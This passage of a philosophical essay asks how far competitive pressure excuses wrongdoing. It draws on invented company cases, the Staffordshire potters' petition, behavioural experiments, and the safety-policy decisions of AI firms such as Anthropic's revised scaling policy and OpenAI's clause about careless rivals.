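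They limit this conclusion to institutions that are legitimate or nearly just, and it does not apply neatly to companies. Keeping Corran profitable is part of a director's job, whereas keeping her seat is not part of Desert's. The argument applies better to people whose job is to check. Brack lets Joss sign safety certificates only so that buyers can learn something from his signature, and an AI company's safety testers have their role for the same reason. Ceva and Bagnoli add that pity is more fitting than blame when people who refuse would lose a great deal and nobody protects them, which gives companies a reason to protect them.

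Ceva and Bagnoli also consider officials who, on principle, go along with a corrupt practice they cannot currently change. Such officials are still responsible and, in Ceva and Bagnoli's view, arguably committed to trying to change things later.

### What the excused still owe

Suppose Brack's managers are fully excused for phoning patients at dinner time, since two hundred jobs depend on it. They still have the moral remainder of regret and repair, and they also have duties about the future, because they will face the same choice next week.

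The first duty is to seek a rule that would end the predicament. Joseph Heath argued in his 2018 article on competition and self-regulation that companies that cannot restrain themselves individually have a duty to lobby for regulation that binds them all. This duty makes the excuse of competitive pressure easier to test. If Brack says that it would gladly stop calling if everyone had to, and then pays for a campaign against a ban, its conduct undermines its excuse.

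Iris Marion Young argued for a similar duty on different grounds in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She separated blame for the past from responsibility for the future. In her view, people who take part in processes with unjust results share a responsibility to join others in changing them, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much each should do depends on their power, their privileges, their interest in change and their ability to act together, so Corran should do more than Brack. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who ignore such a responsibility for long enough do become blameworthy. If she is right, Brack's excuse will be weaker in the third winter than in the first unless its managers have written to the regulator by then.

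They should also make a definite offer to restrain themselves if others do the same. Brack could say "we will stop on 1 March if the other four do, and here are our call records", which gives its rivals something to accept. Saying "We hope the industry will do better" would not commit Brack to anything. Hobbes's demand for a constant endeavour to keep the rules seems to require at least a definite offer.

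A company that cannot afford the full cost of doing right can usually afford part of it. Suppose Brack can pay for only a quarter of the cold-room testing. It could still test a quarter of its monitors and send those to the coldest regions. If 10 of the 15 injuries that the test prevents each year would have happened there, Brack would prevent those 10 injuries at a quarter of the cost.

Finally, the company should admit the wrong instead of saying "We had no choice," which informs neither its customers nor the regulator. Brack's customers need to know which monitors it has not tested, and an admission also lets the regulator know that there is something to fix.

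### The potters' memorial

In the early 1860s a group of Staffordshire pottery owners did several of these things. Marx counts 26 firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, and dates their petition to the government to 1863. It may be slightly older, because it asked for an inquiry of a kind that began in 1862. UK Parliament's *Bill 55 second reading* records a summary of the petition by the minister H. A. Bruce. The owners admitted that their trade stunted children's growth, deformed their spines and kept them ignorant. They said they deplored this but could not prevent it "by any scheme of agreement", because only some employers would join.

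Their explanation is plausible. *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, a local history page, gives a figure of 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire, so the signatories were probably a small minority. According to Bruce, 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the Potteries, usually for eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters. An owner who sent his child workers home after six hours would have paid more to make the same plates.

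The memorial is good evidence that the owners were sincere, because they described the harm plainly and asked for a law that would bind them too. Bruce thought it might be the first campaign against excessive hours that employers had started, and Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864. But the memorial does not show that each owner had done all he could. Bruce mentioned that manufacturers in Glasgow and Newcastle had already replaced some of the children's work with machinery. A Staffordshire owner with enough capital might have done the same without waiting for a law.

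### Asking to be slowed down

The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described the same kind of trap but asked for less than the potters. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research, and did not ask for a limit. They had some reason to ask for less, since a factory inspector could count the children in a pottery, whereas the signatories thought that the tools for pacing the whole field did not yet exist. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

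The signatories also differ in what they can do. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By Young's standard, signing may be most of what a junior engineer can do, but it is only a small part of what a chief executive can do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November Amodei outlined a law that would add risk assessments,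 testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

Anthropic had also said, in a statement Felstead quotes, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". "We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will", but it is a real offer to match others' restraint. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman responded to the proposal for evaluators within a day, promising that OpenAI would do the same.

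A company risks little by asking for a law that nobody expects to pass, so its response to an actual bill is better evidence of good faith. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts that Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly drafted, and Anthropic ended up mildly in favour. But the potters expressed much less doubt about a law that would cost them money.

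### Who gains from the rule

Critics accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* calls his fears convenient because they would crush his competition. Karpf (2026) argues more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since he is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and he expects Amodei to revise them if they get in the company's way.

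Karpf is also sceptical of the evaluators. He argues that if they earn far less than the staff beside them, they will end up applying for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from the same investors. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that they are there because the government requires it. Amodei's plan does ask governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, though. This partly answers the objection, but it still matters who chooses the evaluators, pays them and can send them away.

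The potters also stood to gain, since a law would raise the costs of rivals who worked children longer. That did not make it a bad law, and the children were better off whatever Wedgwood's motives. A rule should be judged by its content. Suppose Corran lobbies for a compulsory cold-room test. If the draft accepts any reliable method, Corran's interest in it is harmless. If it requires a method that Corran has patented, Brack will go bankrupt anyway, and Corran is using the patients' safety to get rid of a competitor. A company can show good faith by supporting a version that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

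### When agreeing to stop may be illegal

Like the potters, AI companies may fail to get everyone to agree, but an agreement between them might also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat an agreed pause as one of these. Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

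Felstead notes that a company pausing alone runs little legal risk but also achieves little. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on public statements, and cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. So a company in this position morally ought to offer publicly to slow down if others do, but that offer can become evidence against it.

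Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle to joint safety work. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect this work with an exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. Others distrust the companies' requests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the proposed exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration. Felstead opposes a general exemption and thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

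Antitrust law is also less of an obstacle than people sometimes suggest. Huamani and Chan report Altman's view that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. The Supreme Court also held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from campaigning together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Antitrust law may therefore excuse an AI company for not signing a pause agreement, but it does not excuse failing to support a binding rule or neglecting precautions the company could take alone.

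### "Full responsibility"

In one passage of Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts full responsibility for its actions and describes its environment as nonideal, citing competition, limited time and resources, and immature science. Askell and colleagues admit that an idealised actor in an idealised world would not be creating Claude in this way.

Anthropic then apologises, on the condition that Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and is bearing costs as a result. It apologises only to the extent that it is contributing to those costs "unnecessarily". That word could allow competition as an excuse again, because a company can describe any cost that its rivals pushed it into as necessary. On a kinder reading, Anthropic is apologising for what it could have avoided and explaining the rest, which is roughly what an agent whose choice was justified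 owes. Either way, the people Anthropic affects need to know which costs it regards as avoidable.

The apology is addressed only to Claude, although the passage also mentions the rest of the world. Corran could act on "we take full responsibility" by paying its customers' hospital bills. No payment could make up for a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic warns about, so Anthropic has to show most of its responsibility beforehand, by limiting the risks it takes and letting outsiders check them.

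## How far pressure lessens blame

Some of the people in these examples still deserved blame, but less than they would have without the pressure. Brack would have closed if it had kept up the cold-room test, and Tadeo would have lost his flat if he had stopped driving to get some sleep. But "less blame" can mean much less or only slightly less, and people who cite competition in their defence seldom say how much they think it lessens their blame.

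Suppose three nurses see a senior doctor give a patient the wrong dose, and none of them reports it. Ana dreads confrontation so much that she feels sick whenever she contradicts anyone, though she would face no other harm for reporting the doctor. Bea speaks up easily, but she would lose her job if she reported the mistake, because the doctor decides whose contracts to renew. Cleo has nothing to fear and doesn't bother. All three do wrong, but most people would blame Cleo more than the other two.

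### Effort and sacrifice

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that how much praise or blame people deserve depends partly on how difficult it was to do the right thing and how much they would have had to sacrifice. Doing the right thing under pressure often requires both great effort and great sacrifice, but it can require one without the other. For example, signing a letter that ends one's career takes little effort but is a great sacrifice.

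Suppose Anselm, the founder of Vell, owns shares in it worth £900 million. His engineers find a fault in a new monitor and ask for eight weeks to fix it. If he agrees, Corran will overtake Vell and his shares will fall to £700 million. He would lose far more money than Tadeo, whose lorry and flat might be worth £150,000. But Tadeo would have nowhere to live and no way to earn a living, while Anselm would live as he does now. If we measure a sacrifice by what it does to a person's life, Anselm's is small. He would lose some influence and the pleasure of being first, which he is entitled to care about, but these losses do little to lessen his blame if the fault puts users in hospital.

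Anselm might still find it very hard to wait. Vell has led the market for ten years, investors phone him at midnight, and he hates losing. If he approved the launch at three in the morning after a week without proper sleep, we might blame him a little less for his bad judgment. But he could have put off the decision until he had slept, or asked a rested colleague to make it.

It also matters why Anselm finds waiting hard. A man who struggles to be polite to waiters because he despises them is no less to blame for being rude. Similarly, if Anselm finds it hard to wait because he cares more about winning than about his customers' safety, his difficulty is part of what we blame him for.

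Anselm may add that if Vell loses its lead, a careless company will take over the market. That would harm customers rather than him, so it belongs to the replacement argument, which has to be judged as a justification. If that argument fails, he can't count the same harm again as a personal sacrifice.

### How easily a person could have acted otherwise

Philosophers have also tried to explain degrees of blame by people's ability to respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an act only if they are suitably able to recognise reasons and act on them. Coates and Swenson (2012) extend this view in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, arguing that a person with more of this ability is more responsible. They measure the ability by how much the situation would have had to change for the person to recognise a sufficient reason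 to do otherwise and act on it, with a smaller change showing greater ability. If Ana would have reported the doctor with a friend sitting beside her, only a small change was needed, so she is more responsible than someone who would have been too panicked to speak whatever happened.

Treating people as less responsible the harder they are to move works well for fear and panic but less well for callousness. Suppose one Corran director would have voted to wait if one more engineer had objected, and another only if the police had arrived. The second director is harder to move, so he seems less responsible by this measure, although he cares less about the users. Coates and Swenson could reply that he was able to respond to the engineers and chose not to, but it is hard to separate what he was able to do from what he would have done.

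Nelkin objects that even a fine-grained measure of responsiveness to reasons leaves out difficulty. Bea and Cleo understand equally well why they should report the doctor and are equally capable of doing it, but only Bea would lose her job for it.

Anselm's ability to respond to reasons seems intact. If he heard that Corran's launch had been delayed by eight weeks, he would let his engineers correct the fault at once. So he recognises the fault as a reason to wait, and he can wait when he has nothing to lose by waiting.

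Bjornsson (2022) gives an account that handles the case of the callous director better. On this view, a person is to blame for something bad if it happened because they responded to moral values less than the standard requires. The degree of blame depends on how bad the outcome is and how far the person fell short. The callous director fell further short than his colleague, so he is more to blame. The standard can depend on how much a person would have to sacrifice, because we can't ask a nurse who would lose her job for speaking up to be as ready to do it as one who has nothing to lose. To apply this account to competition, we need to know what we can fairly ask of competitors, and experiments on how ordinary people behave are relevant to that.

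### Mice and leprosy patients

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a mouse die, and compared those who decided alone with those who traded. The mice were surplus research animals that would normally have died, and the researchers kept alive those that participants spared. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took €10 and let the mouse die. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

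Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. Another criticism, which is easier to test, is that the people who decided alone had one chance to let a mouse die, while the sellers had ten.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore repeated the comparison with 604 participants and added the two missing groups, people who traded once and people who decided alone ten times. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could share 20 francs instead, in which case the researchers made no donation.

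Among people who decided alone, 41 per cent would take 10 francs or less in a single round, and 69 per cent would do so at least once over ten rounds. Among those who bargained, the figures were 42 and 75 per cent. The difference between 69 and 75 per cent could easily be due to chance. So people behaved worse when they had more opportunities, whether or not they were bargaining.

Bartling and colleagues report that, of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 would take 10 francs or less in every round, 30 would never do so, and 27 would do so in some rounds but not others. The researchers suggest that some participants may have treated a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one later, though they did not design the experiment to test this. The share of participants who would take 10 francs or less stayed roughly the same from round to round, so behaviour did not get steadily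 worse.

### Forty-five experiments at once

Two people splitting a sum are trading, but neither is competing with a rival for the trade. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues studied competition more directly by inviting research teams to design online experiments on whether it affects moral behaviour. Of the 95 teams that sent in designs, they chose 50 at random and ran the 45 designs that were completed, with 18,123 participants.

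In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per answer. Those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they reported more correct answers than another participant, so they had more reason to lie. In another design, the person in a group of 25 who did best at a dull task won £10, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

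Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of about −0.09, meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by about 9% of the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random competitor about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

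The results varied widely between designs. Competition clearly made behaviour worse in four of them and clearly improved it in one. Huber and colleagues calculate that a researcher who picked one of these designs at random could expect an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. We can therefore learn little about competition in general from a single experiment, including the one with mice. Competition had no clear effect in the half of the designs that the teams themselves rated highest.

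Competition may affect only some competitors. In The Conversation (2023), researchers who had run one of the experiments reported that only the losers of a number-guessing game became more dishonest. The effect was −0.34, so by the same calculation a non-competitor would behave better than a loser about 60 times in 100. The researchers found this while exploring their data, and nobody had replicated it when they wrote. But it fits the experiment on an imagined AI race, in which participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If the pattern is real, Anselm has a weaker excuse than the head of a company that is already losing, because Vell is ahead.

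### "Someone else might buy it"

Researchers have also tested whether people behave worse when they can say that someone else would do the same thing. In the 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found this effect only where no social norm condemned the selfish act. The version published in 2023 says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

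Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, describe an experimental market run by Ziegler and colleagues (2024) in which moral values eroded completely when others could make the trade if a participant refused. Participants agreed that a norm condemned what they were doing, but did it anyway.

Danzer and Holzmann ran an experiment on 2,414 people in Germany. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris, which emits 180 kg of carbon dioxide, and a €110 train journey, which emits 24 kg. The researchers told one group that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat, and told another that the seat might stay empty. Some randomly chosen participants received the €25 difference if they had picked the flight, or had the researchers pay for an equivalent cut in emissions if they had picked the train. In the preliminary results, both statements led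 to more selfish choices, and the one about the empty seat had the larger effect.

The statement that someone else might fly made the selfish choice feel more acceptable to participants, but it didn't increase what they would give up by taking the train. Likewise, a company that says "someone else would sell it" may be describing what made its decision comfortable, which is no reason to blame it less.

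Holzmann (2026) reports a further experiment in which total harm rose. The evidence suggested that it rose because participants replaced others, not because they expected others to replace them. If so, people who say that someone else would have taken their place may sometimes be right, but only because others are willing to act as they do.

Observers take replaceability into account. In Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), *If not me, then who?*, participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together. The more other carpenters were available, the less responsible participants judged the carpenter to be for the ship. The experiments covered only good outcomes and tested judgments of contribution rather than blame. Still, a company that wants less blame for a harmful product because others would have made it should expect less credit for a useful one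 for the same reason.

### Bill and the hijackers

Observers also care whether a person wanted to do what they were forced to do. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, gave students a story about Bill, whose wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank. In some versions Bill has forgiven them both and is horrified, while in others he has already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the chance.

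The researchers also varied the pressure on Bill. In the moderate version, soldiers have surrounded the plane and Bill might be able to stall or fight back. In the severe version, he faces four machine guns, and the hijackers will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In the most extreme version, the hijackers inject him with a drug that makes him unable to disobey. Students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

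| | Moderate pressure | Severe pressure | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

More pressure lowered the responsibility ratings whether or not Bill wanted to kill Frank, but wanting to kill him raised them at every level of pressure. The students held a willing Bill under severe pressure more responsible than a reluctant Bill who had a chance to resist. Other students, who read a version in which nobody forced Bill to act, rated his responsibility at 6.44. So observers seem to think pressure lessens a willing person's responsibility, whereas Frankfurt held that a threat makes no difference to the responsibility of someone who acts for his own reasons.

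The experiments that varied Bill's wishes included only 120 students, all from philosophy classes at one university, and about eight students read each of the drug versions. The ratings also measure students' judgments, which may differ from how much blame Bill deserves. But they suggest that a founder who had always wanted to move fastest will get less sympathy for citing competition as an excuse than one who argued for delay.

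### From what people do to what we can ask of them

People often do things that almost everyone condemns. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs at the leprosy patient's expense, and all but one expected most to call it inappropriate. Yet 62 per cent of those who decided alone in a single round were willing to do it for 20 francs or less. The fact that most people would take the money does not excuse them, because refusing meant giving up only 20 francs.

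How often people give in to pressure matters more when we compare it with how often they would do the same thing without it. Suppose that 10 in every 100 directors would ship a monitor with a known fault even if they had no competitors, and 15 would do so with a rival about to launch. Since the other 85 would hold out, it is fair to ask directors to do so. If instead 95 would ship it with a rival about to launch, including many with long records of putting safety first, we would have some reason to think that we were asking too much of them, just as the law requires only reasonable firmness. The patients would still have a complaint. Most Staffordshire pottery owners employed children for long hours, which may make us slower to single out one owner, but that did not make the children any better off.

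The 45 experiments on competition are much closer to the case in which most people resist the pressure. They count against the claim that rivalry alone is so powerful that hardly anyone can behave well. But the participants were competing with strangers online for small sums, and researchers can't threaten people with the loss of a business they have spent twenty years building. So the experiments don't show how people behave when they face ruin. They are more relevant to Anselm, who does not face ruin.

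### Leaders who knew about the pressure

Company leaders usually chose the role, and many knew beforehand what competition would be like. Leaders of AI companies can hardly claim they weren't warned, since some of them signed the July statement describing the pressure. There is a good case for holding such people to a higher standard, because they accepted the position and its rewards, and their decisions can harm many more people than a nurse's can.

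Knowing about the pressure also helps people resist it. *Situationism and Agency* discusses psychological experiments in which small features of a situation change how people behave, and argues that people who know about such influences can counteract them better. A leader who knows that deadlines make people careless can arrange for decisions to depend less on willpower. In a year when nobody was pressing him, Anselm could easily have given his head of safety the power to stop any launch and kept enough cash to survive a three-month delay.

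In the ten-round experiment, 27 of 98 people sometimes held out and sometimes gave in. This suggests that a founder who faces the same temptation every quarter should not assume that resisting it last time means he will resist it again.

One objection is that knowing about pressure in advance does not make it any easier to resist. If Bea had known when she took the job that the doctor punished complaints, she would still lose her income by reporting him. It would be harsh to blame her much more for having known, since she may have needed the job. This is a good reason not to raise the standard for everyone who knew about the pressure. A 23-year-old engineer who joined Vell to pay off her student loans knew that the industry was competitive, but she can't give anyone a veto or set aside cash for a delay. Anselm can do both, so he should meet a standard that would be unfair to apply to her.

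Another worry is that a higher standard might deter conscientious people from leading and leave leadership to people who don't mind blame. That might be a reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that leaders deserve less blame. The standard also needn't frighten conscientious people much, because they can meet most of it by preparing.

Preparation can also lessen a leader's blame. Suppose Anselm had set aside cash for a three-month delay, but the repair took five. He kept the monitor off the market until the money ran out and Vell was about to close, then sold it with a clear warning about the remaining fault. He may still have done wrong, but we should blame him far less than a founder who spent the same money on advertising and then said he could not afford to wait.

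## Decisions by AI companies put to the tests

Nobody can dispute the facts about Corran or Anselm, because they are invented. When a real company blames competition, people also disagree about how strong the pressure was and what would have happened if the company had resisted it. The arguments so far suggest seven questions to ask:

1. Which plea is the company making? If it says it did right, it needs evidence about outcomes. If it asks for less blame, it needs evidence about what it stood to lose.
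2. What loss did it face, and who would have suffered it?
3. What else could it have done, including part of what was right?
4. Who bears the harm, and did anyone ask them?
5. Did the pressure actually move the people who decided?
6. Had the company helped to create the pressure?
7. What has it done since to admit the problem, repair the harm or change the rules?

### Anthropic's promise to pause

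In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed that language from the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

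Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. But it moved some harder measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

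In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

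This last reason comes closest to a literal "could not", but the old policy required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards existed. The company could do that even if it could not yet build them.

Anthropic's case would be weak if it were asking to be excused. It admitted in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a loss it expected. The company was not close to ruin either. Karpf pointed out in September that it was winning the race and had just made a profit two quarters in a row.

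Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If Anthropic's share of that risk were only a hundredth, that would still mean 8 million expected deaths, far out of proportion to any commercial loss.

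Anthropic, however, relies on the replacement argument, which also underlies its "calculated bet", rather than on an excuse. If it defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, its new policy requires it to publish what it knows about their safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. The comparison may still be wrong, but outsiders can at least challenge it.

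The policy also promises delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it cannot. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the usual situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

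Withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. Suppose Corran had printed on every box that it would never sell a monitor without the cold-room test. In spring, it removed the words because its rivals might stop testing the next winter, but it kept testing for now. Customers who chose Corran because of the promise would have some reason to complain, but much less than if Corran had left the words on the box and skipped the test.

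Anthropic's promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund describe a footnote to the original policy that let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this clause to apply when a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. This looks like prior fault, because Anthropic benefited from the belief that it had bound itself. The blame for misleading people therefore attaches to its conduct before February 2026 rather than to the change itself.

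Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the new policy, but they came to think it better to be honest than to keep a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk. They still see a danger that other companies will use the change to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

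Anthropic also had alternatives that would have demanded little of it. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required board approval to release models above a certain level of capability. It could also have promised a limited pause, such as stopping for three months, publishing its reasons and then deciding again. That would have been much less demanding than an open-ended promise, and it would have given rivals and governments time to respond.

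### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, and added a provision about competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

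Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI. The worry is that one careless company could lower standards everywhere.

The clause would allow what Kavka calls a defensive violation. But Kavka requires a threat to somebody's vital interests, and the conditions OpenAI lists do not include any loss to OpenAI. OpenAI could use the clause even while it was rich and leading the market. The clause therefore relies on the idea that a safeguard does less good once a rival has made the same danger available without one, rather than on a claim that OpenAI is under pressure.

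That idea is sometimes right. Suppose a hardware shop checks who the buyer is before selling a strong poison, and a new shop across the road sells it to anyone. Of the 20 people a year who want the poison to hurt someone, 15 would buy it from the new shop. The old shop's checks used to stop 20 people a year and now stop 5. If the checks are a great nuisance to farmers, the case for keeping them is weaker than it was, but dropping them would still let 5 more people a year buy poison to hurt someone.

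OpenAI's promise not to "meaningfully" increase the risk would presumably rule out arming those 5. But Glover's bandit example shows how such a promise can fail. If five AI companies each make an adjustment that raises the risk too little to be meaningful, the total increase may be large.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is also less reassuring than it sounds. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30, the promise would let OpenAI drop to 31. If the rival then dropped to 10, OpenAI could drop to 11. The limit would depend on the least protective company in the industry, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

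The clause has some merits. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a system, which partly answers Heath's worry that companies will act on suspicions about one another. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge any change, so the public would know that something had gone wrong. The clause may even discourage carelessness, because a rival gains less by dropping a safeguard if OpenAI is likely to follow. All these merits depend on OpenAI saying openly that it is using the clause and showing its evidence.

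In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September it was still applying the framework, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement that contains the clause, so the clause seems to have been in force then. The revision may change or remove it. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI strengthening, not lowering, its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

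A company that wants permission to follow careless rivals should support rules that would stop them being careless. OpenAI is open to criticism here. New York state assembly member Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments have not yet required. This is to its credit, but a safeguard that only OpenAI adopts does nothing about the careless rival the clause is meant to address.

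### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff. He wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and that this would probably enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". But he thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

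Amodei also gave competition as a reason. He wrote that Anthropic had tried and failed to stop AI companies from growing ever closer to Gulf governments, which left it at a disadvantage to rivals willing to build huge data centres there. He still opposed building such data centres and wanted purely financial investment.

This is close to what Aristotle meant by a mixed action, since Amodei presents the investment as something he would rather not accept but does because of the circumstances. The message is also unusually good evidence of motive. Companies choose their public explanations carefully, but Amodei was writing to colleagues and said his reason was to stay at the frontier. The message records what he believed at the time.

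The message does not support an excuse, though. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion that March, so it was not about to close, and falling a little behind would not have threatened anybody's vital interests. Amodei was defending Anthropic's position in the race, which matters morally only if the world is better off with the company at the frontier than slightly behind it.

Suppose a Gulf fund that holds $500 billion invests $1 billion in an AI company and the stake triples in value. The fund gains $2 billion, which increases its wealth by 0.4 per cent. This makes little difference to how the government treats a journalist it has imprisoned, so it adds little to the harm she suffers, but she could rightly object that nobody asked her.

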